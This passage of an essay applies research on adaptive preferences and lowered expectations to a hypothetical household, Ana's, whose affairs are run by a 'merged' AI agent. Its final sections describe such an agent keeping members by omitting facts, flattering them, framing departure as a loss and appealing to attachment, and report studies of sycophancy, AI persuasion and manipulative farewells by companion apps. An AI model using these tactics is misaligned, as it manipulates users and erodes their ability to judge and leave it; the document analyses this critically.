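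If the merged agent is certain to require two years' notice from any household that leaves, these results suggest that Ana will come to care less about being able to leave quickly. If the members have yet to vote on the rule, she will probably care more, even if she expects to lose the vote.

This is hard to reconcile with the emigration experiments. Their participants read that leaving Canada would become harder, not impossible, and Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons hold that incomplete restrictions should provoke resistance. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of experiments measured different attitudes. The emigration studies asked people to judge the country, while the later ones asked about the restriction itself or the freedom it removed. If so, Ana might resent the notice period and value her freedom to leave more, while becoming more forgiving about the wetland. Researchers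 could test this by measuring both attitudes in the same people.

People's reactions to a restriction depend on attention as well as certainty. In *Response to restrictive policies* (2013), Laurin, Kay and colleagues found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or if something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Both conditions could apply to Ana. The merged agent could present a ten-year contract as a saving on her energy bill, and she joined partly to avoid having to think about such things.

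### Attitudes before and after a change takes effect

People who read a paragraph about speed limits in a laboratory know that it may not affect them. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin tested whether people viewed real changes more favourably once those changes took effect.

The first was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 the following week, and the second group was more positive about it. The two groups were different people, recruited through Facebook, so they may have differed from the start.

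The second study surveyed 248 smokers twice in Ontario, where a new law banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that smokers who took the second survey before the ban gave the same account of their earlier smoking as they had the first time. Those who took it after the ban said they had smoked less in the banned places than they had first reported. They seem to have revised their memories so that the ban would feel like less of a loss. Ana might likewise come to remember that she hardly ever visited the wetland.

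In the third study, 621 Americans rated Donald Trump's coming presidency three times, in December 2016, a week before the January inauguration, and just after it. Their ratings rose after the inauguration. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) reports that they rose even among people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought Trump had performed badly on the day. The rise also didn't depend on whether people said they had learned something new about him. Laurin had registered the design and analysis in advance, which makes this the most careful of the three studies. But everyone lived through the same inauguration, so there was no comparison group, and something else that week may have contributed.

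### Doubts about the evidence

Elster explained sour grapes by cognitive dissonance, but two of the standard experiments on dissonance have problems. One is the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, and psychologists took this to show that choosing changes what people like.

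Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the gap between ratings can widen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates a blue mug and a red mug at 6 each, but these ratings are slightly off, and accurate ones would be 7 for the blue and 5 for the red. She will probably choose the blue mug, and when she rates them again, her answers may well be closer to 7 and 5. Her choice only revealed a preference she already had, even though it looks as if choosing moved the ratings apart.

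Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though a narrower version of it holds. They also pointed out that researchers have found the same widening in designs that should avoid the flaw, including experiments in which people choose blind. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped what they chose for what they rejected, and also concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

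The flaw only slightly weakens the experiments that matter most for Ana. The students in Gilbert and Ebert's experiment all chose their posters before learning whether they could exchange them, so any false widening should have been about the same in both groups. The emigration experiments involved no choice between items, so the flaw doesn't affect them.

The other method is induced compliance, in which people write an essay defending a view they reject. Dissonance theory predicts that they will move towards that view more if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). They found no detectable difference in attitudes between people who felt free to refuse and people who did not. Both groups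 differed from people who wrote about something neutral, so writing the essay seems to have shifted attitudes. This makes it harder to argue that Ana will defend the merged agent because she signed up voluntarily. The study does not test what happens when she thinks she can't leave.

The restricted-exit result also depends on a wider theory, system justification, which holds that people are motivated to see the systems they live under as fair, sometimes against their own interests. Laurin suggested that the poor might be especially motivated to defend a system because they are least able to leave it. *Across borders and time* (Valdes, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. In data from 42 countries, people's support for the system mostly followed their own interests and those of their group. A study of New Zealand's 2023 election found the same general pattern among people on the winning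 and losing sides. But among disadvantaged people on the losing side, a sense that the system was under threat explained continued support better than optimism about the future did, which favours system justification. Valdes was testing the general theory and did not manipulate whether people could leave. Still, the findings suggest that members who are badly served by a merged agent will often say so.

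### What this predicts for Ana

Suppose the merged agent proposes its two-year notice period in January, the members vote on it in March, and it takes effect in June. Until the vote, Ana can hope to stop the rule, so she is likely to resent it and think about leaving more than she used to. If the members approve it and she sees no way to avoid it, her resistance should weaken, perhaps most noticeably in the days after it takes effect. By autumn she may be telling friends that two years is reasonable.

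Ana is more likely to accept membership if she also depends heavily on the merged agent. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Do People Defend Unjust, Inept, and Corrupt Systems?* lists four situations that lead people to defend a system: a threat to the system, dependence on it, inability to escape it, and little personal control. A merged agent that runs Ana's energy, insurance and tax could easily put her in the last three at once.

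News of a successful departure could undo some of this, because it would show her that leaving is still possible. *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (Lueders 2021) argues that letting some people out of an authoritarian state that restricts emigration creates new demand to leave. It also argues that making people struggle for an exit visa can help a regime identify likely troublemakers and let some of them go, which makes it more stable. This kind of selective departure matters for interpreting a survey of members. If the most dissatisfied households are the ones that persist until they get out, the rest will look more contented on average even if nobody has changed her mind.

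These predictions are much more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size or duration. Most of the experiments put people under a restriction that had no practical effect on them, and measured their attitudes within minutes. Probably few of the Canadians were planning to emigrate, and none had to live with the consequences of staying. Ana, by contrast, has lost a wetland she cared about and pays for the arrangement every month.

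Higher stakes do not necessarily make a person more accepting of a restriction. In the speed-limit experiment, having more at stake seems to have strengthened both acceptance and resistance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons also expect some restrictions to be too sudden or abhorrent for people to accept, even when the restrictions are certain. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

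Time could also either strengthen or weaken Ana's excuses. Over a year they may become settled opinions, but she will also receive twelve energy bills, talk to neighbours who left, and see the building site where the wetland used to be. Gilbert and Ebert's photography students gave their last answers about eleven days after choosing, and the Americans gave theirs within three days of the inauguration. Neither study can show whether a change of heart that begins in the first week lasts a year.

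## Lowered expectations: the capabilities approach to adapted wants

In a case of sour grapes, a person starts out wanting something. Ana wanted to leave, came to think she couldn't, and then decided that leaving wasn't worth much. But people can also be content with very little because they have never had or expected more, and they may have no want to give up. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about people like this, often poor women in India, and both concluded that satisfaction is a bad measure of how well someone is doing. They proposed looking at capabilities, the real opportunities a person has to do or be things, whether or not she uses them.

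### Sen's case against satisfaction

In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) describes a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen finds it unbelievable that this man is doing well just because he is happy. Happiness is one good thing in a life, but it can't be the only one that counts.

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains why people might lower their expectations. People who see no prospect of change can avoid much disappointment by wanting only what seems feasible and enjoying small mercies. This is a sensible way to cope, but it means measures of happiness will understate the hardship of people who have got used to it.

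Measuring well-being by satisfaction affects who gets help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) recounts Sen's example of a disabled person who is easily pleased and an able-bodied person who is very hard to please. Making them equally happy would require giving more to the able-bodied person. A merged agent that tried to keep 5,000 households equally satisfied would spend the most on the fussiest. It would spend little on households that had learned to expect little, and its records would list them as satisfied.

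Economists sometimes use satisfaction in another way, by asking which of two situations a person ranks higher. Sen shows that the two methods can give conflicting results even when a person's rankings never change. These made-up scores illustrate this with Ana's case.

| | Life outside, with the wetland | Life inside, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's satisfaction in year one | 6 | 4 |
| Ana's satisfaction in year four | 9 | 7 |

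Suppose she lived outside in year one and lives inside by year four. Her satisfaction has risen from 6 to 7, but in both years she would have been happier outside than inside. Her expectations have fallen, so almost anything would please her more than it used to. With sour grapes, her opinion of life outside would have dropped instead. Sen does not find it puzzling that a person can still value something but have "learnt to be happy and satisfied without it".

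Sen doesn't think desire is a reliable measure either. Valuing something is a good reason to desire it, but if someone asks why you value it, "because I desire it" is usually a poor answer. So if Ana no longer has any desire to leave, leaving may still have value, even for her.

Capabilities are meant to capture what these measures miss. A fasting person may be as badly nourished as a starving person, but the fasting person could eat. Similarly, two households inside the merged agent might pay the same bills and feel equally content even though only one of them is able to leave.

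### The women who didn't miss clean water

Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes meeting women in a desert area outside Mahabubnagar, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished, and their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived to raise their awareness, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions. They knew no other way of living, and they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy.

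After the programme the women were much less contented. They pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, kept flies off their food, and washed more often. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered almost in chorus, "We are cleaner now." They were happy with the improvements and would not have gone back. A government that judged the programme by how satisfied the women were with their circumstances might have counted it as a failure.

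Nussbaum finds Elster's account too narrow for women like these, who never had a desire for clean water to give up. Nobody could have detected their adaptation by looking for a lost desire or asking whether they felt frustrated.

Nussbaum also thinks Elster condemns too much. Children who want to fly give up the idea and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum once hoped to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such hopes eventually settle for what they can do. These are sour grapes of a sort, and they seem harmless. Nussbaum thinks the women's case is different because people have a right to clean water and adequate food. So we need an account of what people are owed before we can tell which adaptations should worry us.

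The best-known figures on lowered expectations, which Nussbaum reports from Sen's work, come from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective of the two. Yet widows in India tended to be especially badly off for food and health care. The figures don't show how much of the gap came from lowered expectations. Some widows may have known they were ill and kept quiet about it, and Nussbaum adds that men who had lost the wives who looked after them may have felt unusually sorry for themselves.

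Two other women in the book had adapted to different degrees. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She always thought the violence was bad, but saw it as part of a woman's lot rather than a violation of her rights. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and she didn't object. Nussbaum concludes that people like Jayamma have to see first that their situation is bad and then that they have a right to something better, whereas Vasanti only had to take the second step.

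Ana is more like Vasanti. She knew at the time that losing the wetland was bad, and she may have come to think that such losses come with membership.

### Khader's three conditions

The philosopher Serene Khader developed the idea into a definition. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* sets it out, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing;
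- she formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing;
- we don't think she would have formed it in better conditions.

Khader elsewhere states the last condition as an expectation that the person would change the preference if their conditions improved. A preference can meet one version of the condition and not the other. A man who grew up hungry might never have become a miser if he had grown up in a richer home, but he could be too set in his ways to stop now.

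Khader deliberately keeps "basic flourishing" fairly vague, because people from different cultures agree more about the basics of a good life than about the details. The women near Mahabubnagar clearly meet her definition, since bad water prevents basic flourishing. Ana's case is less clear. If she stays because she has soured on leaving, Elster would call her preference adaptive, but Khader would first ask whether staying harms her in some basic way. Ana is warm, solvent and well fed, and although losing a wetland is sad, most people live without one.

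Khader also warns against finding adaptation where there is none. An observer might attribute Ana's behaviour to her state of mind when it is really due to her circumstances, such as an energy contract with seven years to run. If she still cares about the wetland but has used the cheaper energy to cut her hours at work, he might overlook the trade-off. Or he might fail to recognise a good life because it is unlike his own, and see it as a loss that she never has to speak to an insurer.

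Poor people who don't protest can be just as easy to misread. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* cites Khader's point that women who see little value in education may seem to feel inferior, but often compare themselves with their peers in ways that show a clear sense of their own worth.

### What exactly has changed in Ana

"Preference" covers several states of mind, and it matters which of them has adapted. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word with "choices", "beliefs", "desires" and "values". Any of these states could explain why Ana says she wants to stay.

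If only her choice has adapted, she still wants to leave and thinks it would be good for her, but she stays because leaving is too hard. Making it easier would be enough to change her choice. If a belief has adapted, she may think that no household could manage its own taxes, and meeting one that does might correct her. If a desire has adapted, she can agree that leaving would be good for her and still not want to. Facts might not bring the desire back, but a few weeks of handling her own money might.

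An adapted value is harder to deal with. Suppose Ana used to think people should make the main decisions about their own lives, and now considers that attitude selfish and typical of bad neighbours. The article argues that values like this are central to a person's sense of who she is and what her life means. Trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict and distress, and could make her less able to act. Anyone who wanted to help her would have to weigh those harms, and might decide to leave her alone.

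Some communities also have sacred values, which their members treat as infinitely important and refuse to compare with anything else. If the households came to see loyalty to each other this way, just asking Ana to weigh up leaving could offend her. But she might once have felt the same about the wetland. If so, no reduction in her energy bill could have made up for losing it, and the merged agent was wrong from the start to give it a score.

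### Richer, content and out of practice

For three years the merged agent has compared Ana's insurance policies, filed her taxes and dealt with the planners. She is comfortable, but she may now be much worse at judging such things for herself, and that would be a more basic loss than the wetland.

Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reproduces in full. The two most relevant to this loss are practical reason, which includes being able to reflect critically on how to plan one's life, and control over one's political and material environment. The other eight are life, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and imagination, emotions, affiliation, relations with other species, and play. Nussbaum holds that everyone is entitled to at least a minimum of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of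 another. So a lower energy bill couldn't compensate Ana if she fell below the minimum for practical reason.

Sen's account of how people use resources shows why this also affects Ana's ability to leave. A bicycle gives you mobility only if you can ride it, your society lets you, and the roads are decent. Sen calls these conditions conversion factors because they determine how far a person can turn a resource into something she can do. Ana's savings and legal right to leave are resources, like the bicycle. If she no longer knows how to run her affairs, she may have the same right to leave as on the day she joined but much less real opportunity to use it.

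Studies of people who work with AI suggest that this could happen, though none has tested a household's affairs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In the three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without the tool. The drop is surprising because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

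In a randomised experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Among those who used it, the ones who asked it to explain things did much better than the ones who handed it the work. If the same is true of managing a household, Ana might keep most of her skill by asking the merged agent for its reasons, but she joined partly so that she wouldn't have to.

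People often lose skills without much harm. Most of us can't mend our own shoes, and someone who has used an accountant for twenty years may not remember how to fill in a tax form. Losing such a skill doesn't by itself mean that a person lacks a central capability. Nussbaum also allows people to leave their opportunities unused, as a monk does when he fasts. If Ana could take back her affairs after a few months of practice, she has chosen not to exercise a capability she still has.

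Ana can sack an accountant and ask another whether the first was any good, but the merged agent handles nearly everything, including much of what she knows about the alternatives, so she is losing the skills she would need to judge it. The philosopher John Alexander argues that a capability should not depend on other people's favour. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disabled person can go out whenever she likes, but only because friends and volunteers agree to take her. On Alexander's view, she still lacks something that her own adapted car or a legal right to transport would provide. Ana likewise depends on the merged agent continuing to run her affairs well.

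If her loss is serious enough, her wish to stay could be adaptive by Khader's definition after all, because it would conflict with a basic part of her flourishing and she would have formed it while that part was shrinking.

### Dorsey's doubt that adaptation matters

Philosophers generally give people's preferences considerable weight in deciding what is right, what is good for a person and what is just, but adaptive preferences seem to be an exception. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) denies that they are a special category, arguing that when an adaptive preference is bad, the adaptation isn't what makes it bad.

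Another member, Carl, has always hated paperwork and was delighted to hand it over. He is now as helpless as Ana. She became helpless by giving up on leaving, while he never wanted to leave, but if helplessness is bad for her, it seems just as bad for him. How her preference formed adds nothing to the complaint. Nussbaum's examples seem to support Dorsey, because the would-be opera singer and the women near Mahabubnagar all adapted, and the difference between them is what they went without.

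One reply, also used in cases of sour grapes, is that some adaptation involves an error of reasoning, and Carl has not made that error. This reply is less helpful for lowered expectations, because the women near Mahabubnagar had hardly reasoned about clean water at all.

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, offers a reply that suits them better. A preference can be adaptive in the sense that it is an unreliable guide to what a person is entitled to, and calling it adaptive doesn't require us to call her irrational. Begon applies this to disability, arguing that a theory of fair distribution can sometimes set aside disabled people's preferences without insulting their judgement or their culture. Ana's contentment would normally be some evidence that the merged agent treats her well, but it is hardly evidence at all if she would have become content however it treated her. Carl's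 contentment may be better evidence, because he liked the arrangement before he had time to get used to it.

The history of a preference can also show what would help. Khader's definition covers people whose preferences came from bad conditions, so better conditions have a reasonable chance of changing those preferences. More food would not help someone who starves himself out of vanity, even though his preference also conflicts with his flourishing.

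Dorsey therefore seems right that if Ana's situation is bad, adaptation isn't what makes it bad. But adaptation is still a reason to distrust the usual evidence that her situation isn't bad. That reason is about as strong whether she lost a want or never had one.

None of this settles whether her agreement to stay is valid, because people can validly agree to things that leave them worse off. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is roughly her pursuit of whatever goals she has. Someone might pursue her goals at the expense of her well-being, for example by giving up a promising career to campaign for global justice. Ana might likewise stay for the sake of the poorest households, knowing that she would do better on her own. Practical reason is the capability that bears most directly on her consent, because she has to use it to decide. If she has lost so much of it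 that she can't compare staying with leaving, the problem with her agreement is not only that it is bad for her.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

Calling Ana deprived assumes that running your own affairs is an important part of a good life. Plenty of people would disagree. Members of a religious order give up most decisions about money, and many families leave those decisions to one person.

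Critics have raised this point against the capabilities approach from the beginning. John Rawls objected that a just society should be neutral between ideas of the good life and should give people fair shares of general-purpose resources to use as they like. Frances Stewart suggested that Nussbaum's list reflects the values of a typical American liberal. Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that the list had barely changed since Nussbaum first drew it up from Aristotle, despite years of conversation with people in other cultures.

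Nussbaum replies that the list covers opportunities, which people are free not to use, and that its items are vague enough for each society to fill in. Germany and the United States can both protect free speech while drawing its limits differently. Nussbaum also distinguishes arguing for the list from adopting it, and says adoption should be up to the people concerned.

*Women and Human Development* also argues that the alternatives depend on value judgements too. The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to correct people's desires without assuming anything about what is good. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. One of his examples of irrational desire was a wealthy man who had grown up poor and still ate stale bread to save money for his old age. Brandt thought that early deprivation had exaggerated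 the man's desire for security. But Nussbaum points out that you can't call a desire exaggerated without some view of how strong it ought to be. Anyone who tried to work out what Ana "really" wants by correcting her for too much caution or trust would likewise need a view of how cautious or trusting she ought to be. This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid value judgements altogether, but it doesn't show that Nussbaum's own judgements are right.

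Sen refuses to give a fixed list of capabilities and leaves the choice to public discussion. People needn't agree on everything for this to work. Suppose four people think that a unit of literacy is worth 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as much as a unit of health. All four will still prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. The person who values literacy most scores the options at 2.5 and 2, and the person who values it least at 2.2 and 1.4. Members of a merged agent might similarly disagree about how much independence is worth and still agree that some trades give up too much of it.

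Adaptation can also distort the discussion. LibreTexts notes that a group with low aspirations may leave things off its list because it thinks them unachievable. If the 5,000 households drew up their list after twenty years of membership, they might not think to include running their own affairs. A list written by outsiders avoids that problem but invites a serious charge of paternalism, since the members could fairly ask who the outsiders are to tell them what matters. It would help if the households wrote their list before joining, while they still had some practice at living without the merged agent, and had to give reasons for anything they later removed.

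### Members who have never lived outside

That option isn't open to everyone. Suppose Ben's daughter, Mia, was born the year the merged agent began. At twenty she says she wants to stay. She has never had a delegate of her own, compared two insurance policies or seen the wetland.

Most ways of detecting adaptation in Ana compare what she wanted before she lost hope of leaving with what she wanted afterwards. Mia has no earlier wish to compare with her present one. If she has adapted, she did so as the women near Mahabubnagar did, and like Jayamma she may have to see that something is missing before she can ask whether she is entitled to it.

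Mia may not even find it natural to ask how she is doing as an individual. Sen discusses reports that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing her family's. Sen rejects the conclusion, drawn by some scholars, that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. People's sense of themselves varies within these societies and can change quickly with politics or paid work, and an undernourished woman is badly off whether or not she thinks about her welfare. Sen adds that inequalities often last by "making allies out of the deprived". Mia might similarly reply that the households are doing very well this year. Her answer could be sincere and true but still be little evidence of how she herself is doing.

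There is some evidence that early experience shapes what people later choose from the options they have. Tania Burchardt analysed data on British people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations reflected their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who had the opportunity to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they stayed. This does not show that their choices were mistaken, and David Clark's review of research on developing countries found only limited support for widespread adaptation. But Burchardt's findings suggest that simply offering Mia an exit at eighteen would not put her in the same position as someone who had grown up outside.

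A trial period outside would be less informative for Mia than for Ana, because Mia would be learning for the first time, and probably badly, things that Ana would be relearning. If Mia came back after three miserable months, she might have discovered that she prefers membership, or only that she had never learned to manage without it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is more relevant to her than the study of Polish doctors, because it concerns skills people fail to acquire in the first place.

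Still, a woman who wants to stay in the country where she has always lived doesn't have an adaptive preference for that reason alone, and it would be unfair to hold Mia to a stricter standard only because an AI agent runs her household. On Khader's account, we should look at the conditions she grew up in. If she managed some of her own money as a teenager, knew families who had left, and learned to question what the merged agent recommended, her wish to stay deserves as much respect as anyone's attachment to home. If the merged agent did all of these things for her, or kept her from them, we have much less reason to think she would want the same life after a better upbringing.

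## How curated information and advice change what people want

Ana and Mia could both come to prefer membership without anyone trying to persuade them. But the merged agent also gives advice. Suppose that leaving is now easy, and that Ana knows it. One evening she tells the merged agent that she is thinking of going back to a delegate of her own, and asks what it thinks. Without closing any option or telling her anything false, it could weaken her wish to leave in four ways:

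- leaving out facts about life outside;
- flattering the view she already holds;
- describing departure as a loss;
- appealing to her attachment when she starts to go.

A good friend might also skip the dull parts, agree with Ana when she was right, point out what she would miss, and say they'd be sorry to see her go. So we need to know what each behavior changes in Ana and how it differs from ordinary advice. The evidence comes from chatbots, writing assistants and companion apps.

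### Leaving out facts about life outside

The agent that didn't mention forty successful departures made leaving look unaffordable. An agent could also make leaving look pointless by telling Ana that most households pay more for energy after they leave, without telling her that most would leave again.

Omitting a fact affects what Ana believes but not what she cares about, so she could correct her judgement if someone gave her the missing fact. Every adviser has to select facts. This is ordinary advice when the adviser chooses them by what matters to the client and supplies the rest on request, but not when the adviser leaves out a fact because it would have changed the client's mind.

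*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a similar case, in which people wrote with an AI assistant that offered opinionated suggestions. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. The study was not designed to show cause and effect.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a language model assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

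Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who saw AI suggestions favouring testing ended up nearly half a point more favourable to it, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks beforehand and found similar shifts on topics such as the death penalty and fracking.

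Most participants thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. So if Ana drafted a letter to the other households with the merged agent's help, she might move towards its view even if she rejected every phrase it offered. However, these assistants supplied one-sided arguments as well as leaving out the other side, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of omission.

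An agent that talks can also supply far more information than a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British adults rated a policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Elite debaters, some of them world champions, moved them by about 8 points. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to humans.

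The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so the AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. A merged agent could give Ana thirty true reasons to stay before a neighbour finished typing one reason to leave. But Ana has experienced years of bills and the loss of a wetland, and people with that much personal experience of an issue may be harder to persuade.

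### Flattering the member's present view

Suppose Ana remarks that she would probably make a mess of her own finances, and the merged agent praises her for being realistic. She will probably enjoy the compliment, and she may become surer of something she only half believed, even though the agent has given her no new information. If she had instead said that leaving would be selfish, praise might settle a question of values she was still thinking about.

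Telling people they are right is ordinary advice if you would also tell them when they were wrong. An agent that flattered Ana about everything wouldn't be giving ordinary advice, but it wouldn't reliably keep her as a member, because it would praise her wish to leave as warmly as her doubts about leaving. Flattery would favor her staying only if the agent praised her doubts more than her wish to leave, or if she voiced her doubts more often.

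*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind of influence, defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. In its example, which closely resembles Ana's case, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort his beliefs by convincing him that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort his value judgement by pressing him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or it might distort his action by drafting a public comment for him that misstates his position.

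A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user expressing regret.

| What the conversation might distort | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
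|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up facts | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the one before it because it also covers conversations with only moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Ana's decision about leaving the merged agent is partly financial, but it is also about how she wants to live and what she owes her neighbours, so it is probably closer to the relationships and lifestyle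 conversations than to the software ones.

In conversations where users' beliefs were at risk, the AI most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and seldom made things up. Users had usually asked for agreement, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude obliged. An agent could therefore often agree too readily with Ana without any plan to keep her as a member.

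In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, often because they regretted it. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs still gave high ratings. So if the merged agent misled Ana by agreeing with her, her good opinion of its advice would not show that the advice was sound.

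Moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The trend doesn't show that the models were getting worse, since Anthropic says that sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

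Their framework does not treat deference as a fault in itself. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she knows about her own health, and so could disempower her. Whether that happens depends on the doctor acting in the patient's best interest as she sees it. The merged agent has a similar kind of power over Ana, but doctors have professional training and ethical rules for handling theirs.

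### Loss and attachment at the moment of leaving

Suppose Ana's energy costs £900 a year inside the merged agent and would cost £1,200 outside. The agent could tell her that she would lose a £300 discount by leaving, or that she could run her own affairs for £300 a year. Both descriptions are true and would leave her believing the same facts, but framing affects feelings first. People tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so the first description will probably do more to put her off leaving. Framing is ordinary advice when the adviser describes the losses of staying just as plainly, for instance by telling Ana that members have given up their separate say in planning decisions.

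The merged agent might also appeal to a member's feelings of attachment, saying that it would miss her after all these years or that her neighbours are counting on her. If her departure really would raise their bills, she has good reason to want to know. A friend can honestly say she will miss you, provided she then lets you go, but it is much less clear that an AI agent could.

Companion apps, which offer AI friends and partners, already do this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six of them by having a language model play the user, chat briefly and say goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion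 claimed that it would suffer or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth app, Flourish, run by a public benefit corporation to support mental health, produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently work without manipulation.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. These are the average results for three of the replies.

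| The companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase in engagement at 14-fold, but the baseline was very small, and even the most effective tactic held people for less than two minutes. When the companion hinted that it had more to say, people stayed out of curiosity. With the other tactics, anger explained many of the extra messages. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effect. Among the people who replied to a manipulative farewell, about three quarters said again that they were leaving. So the tactics delayed people's departure, but there is little sign that they changed anyone's mind about leaving.

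The hint about "one more thing" is also weak evidence about loss framing, because it worked by withholding something, whereas the merged agent would describe a loss that Ana could check.

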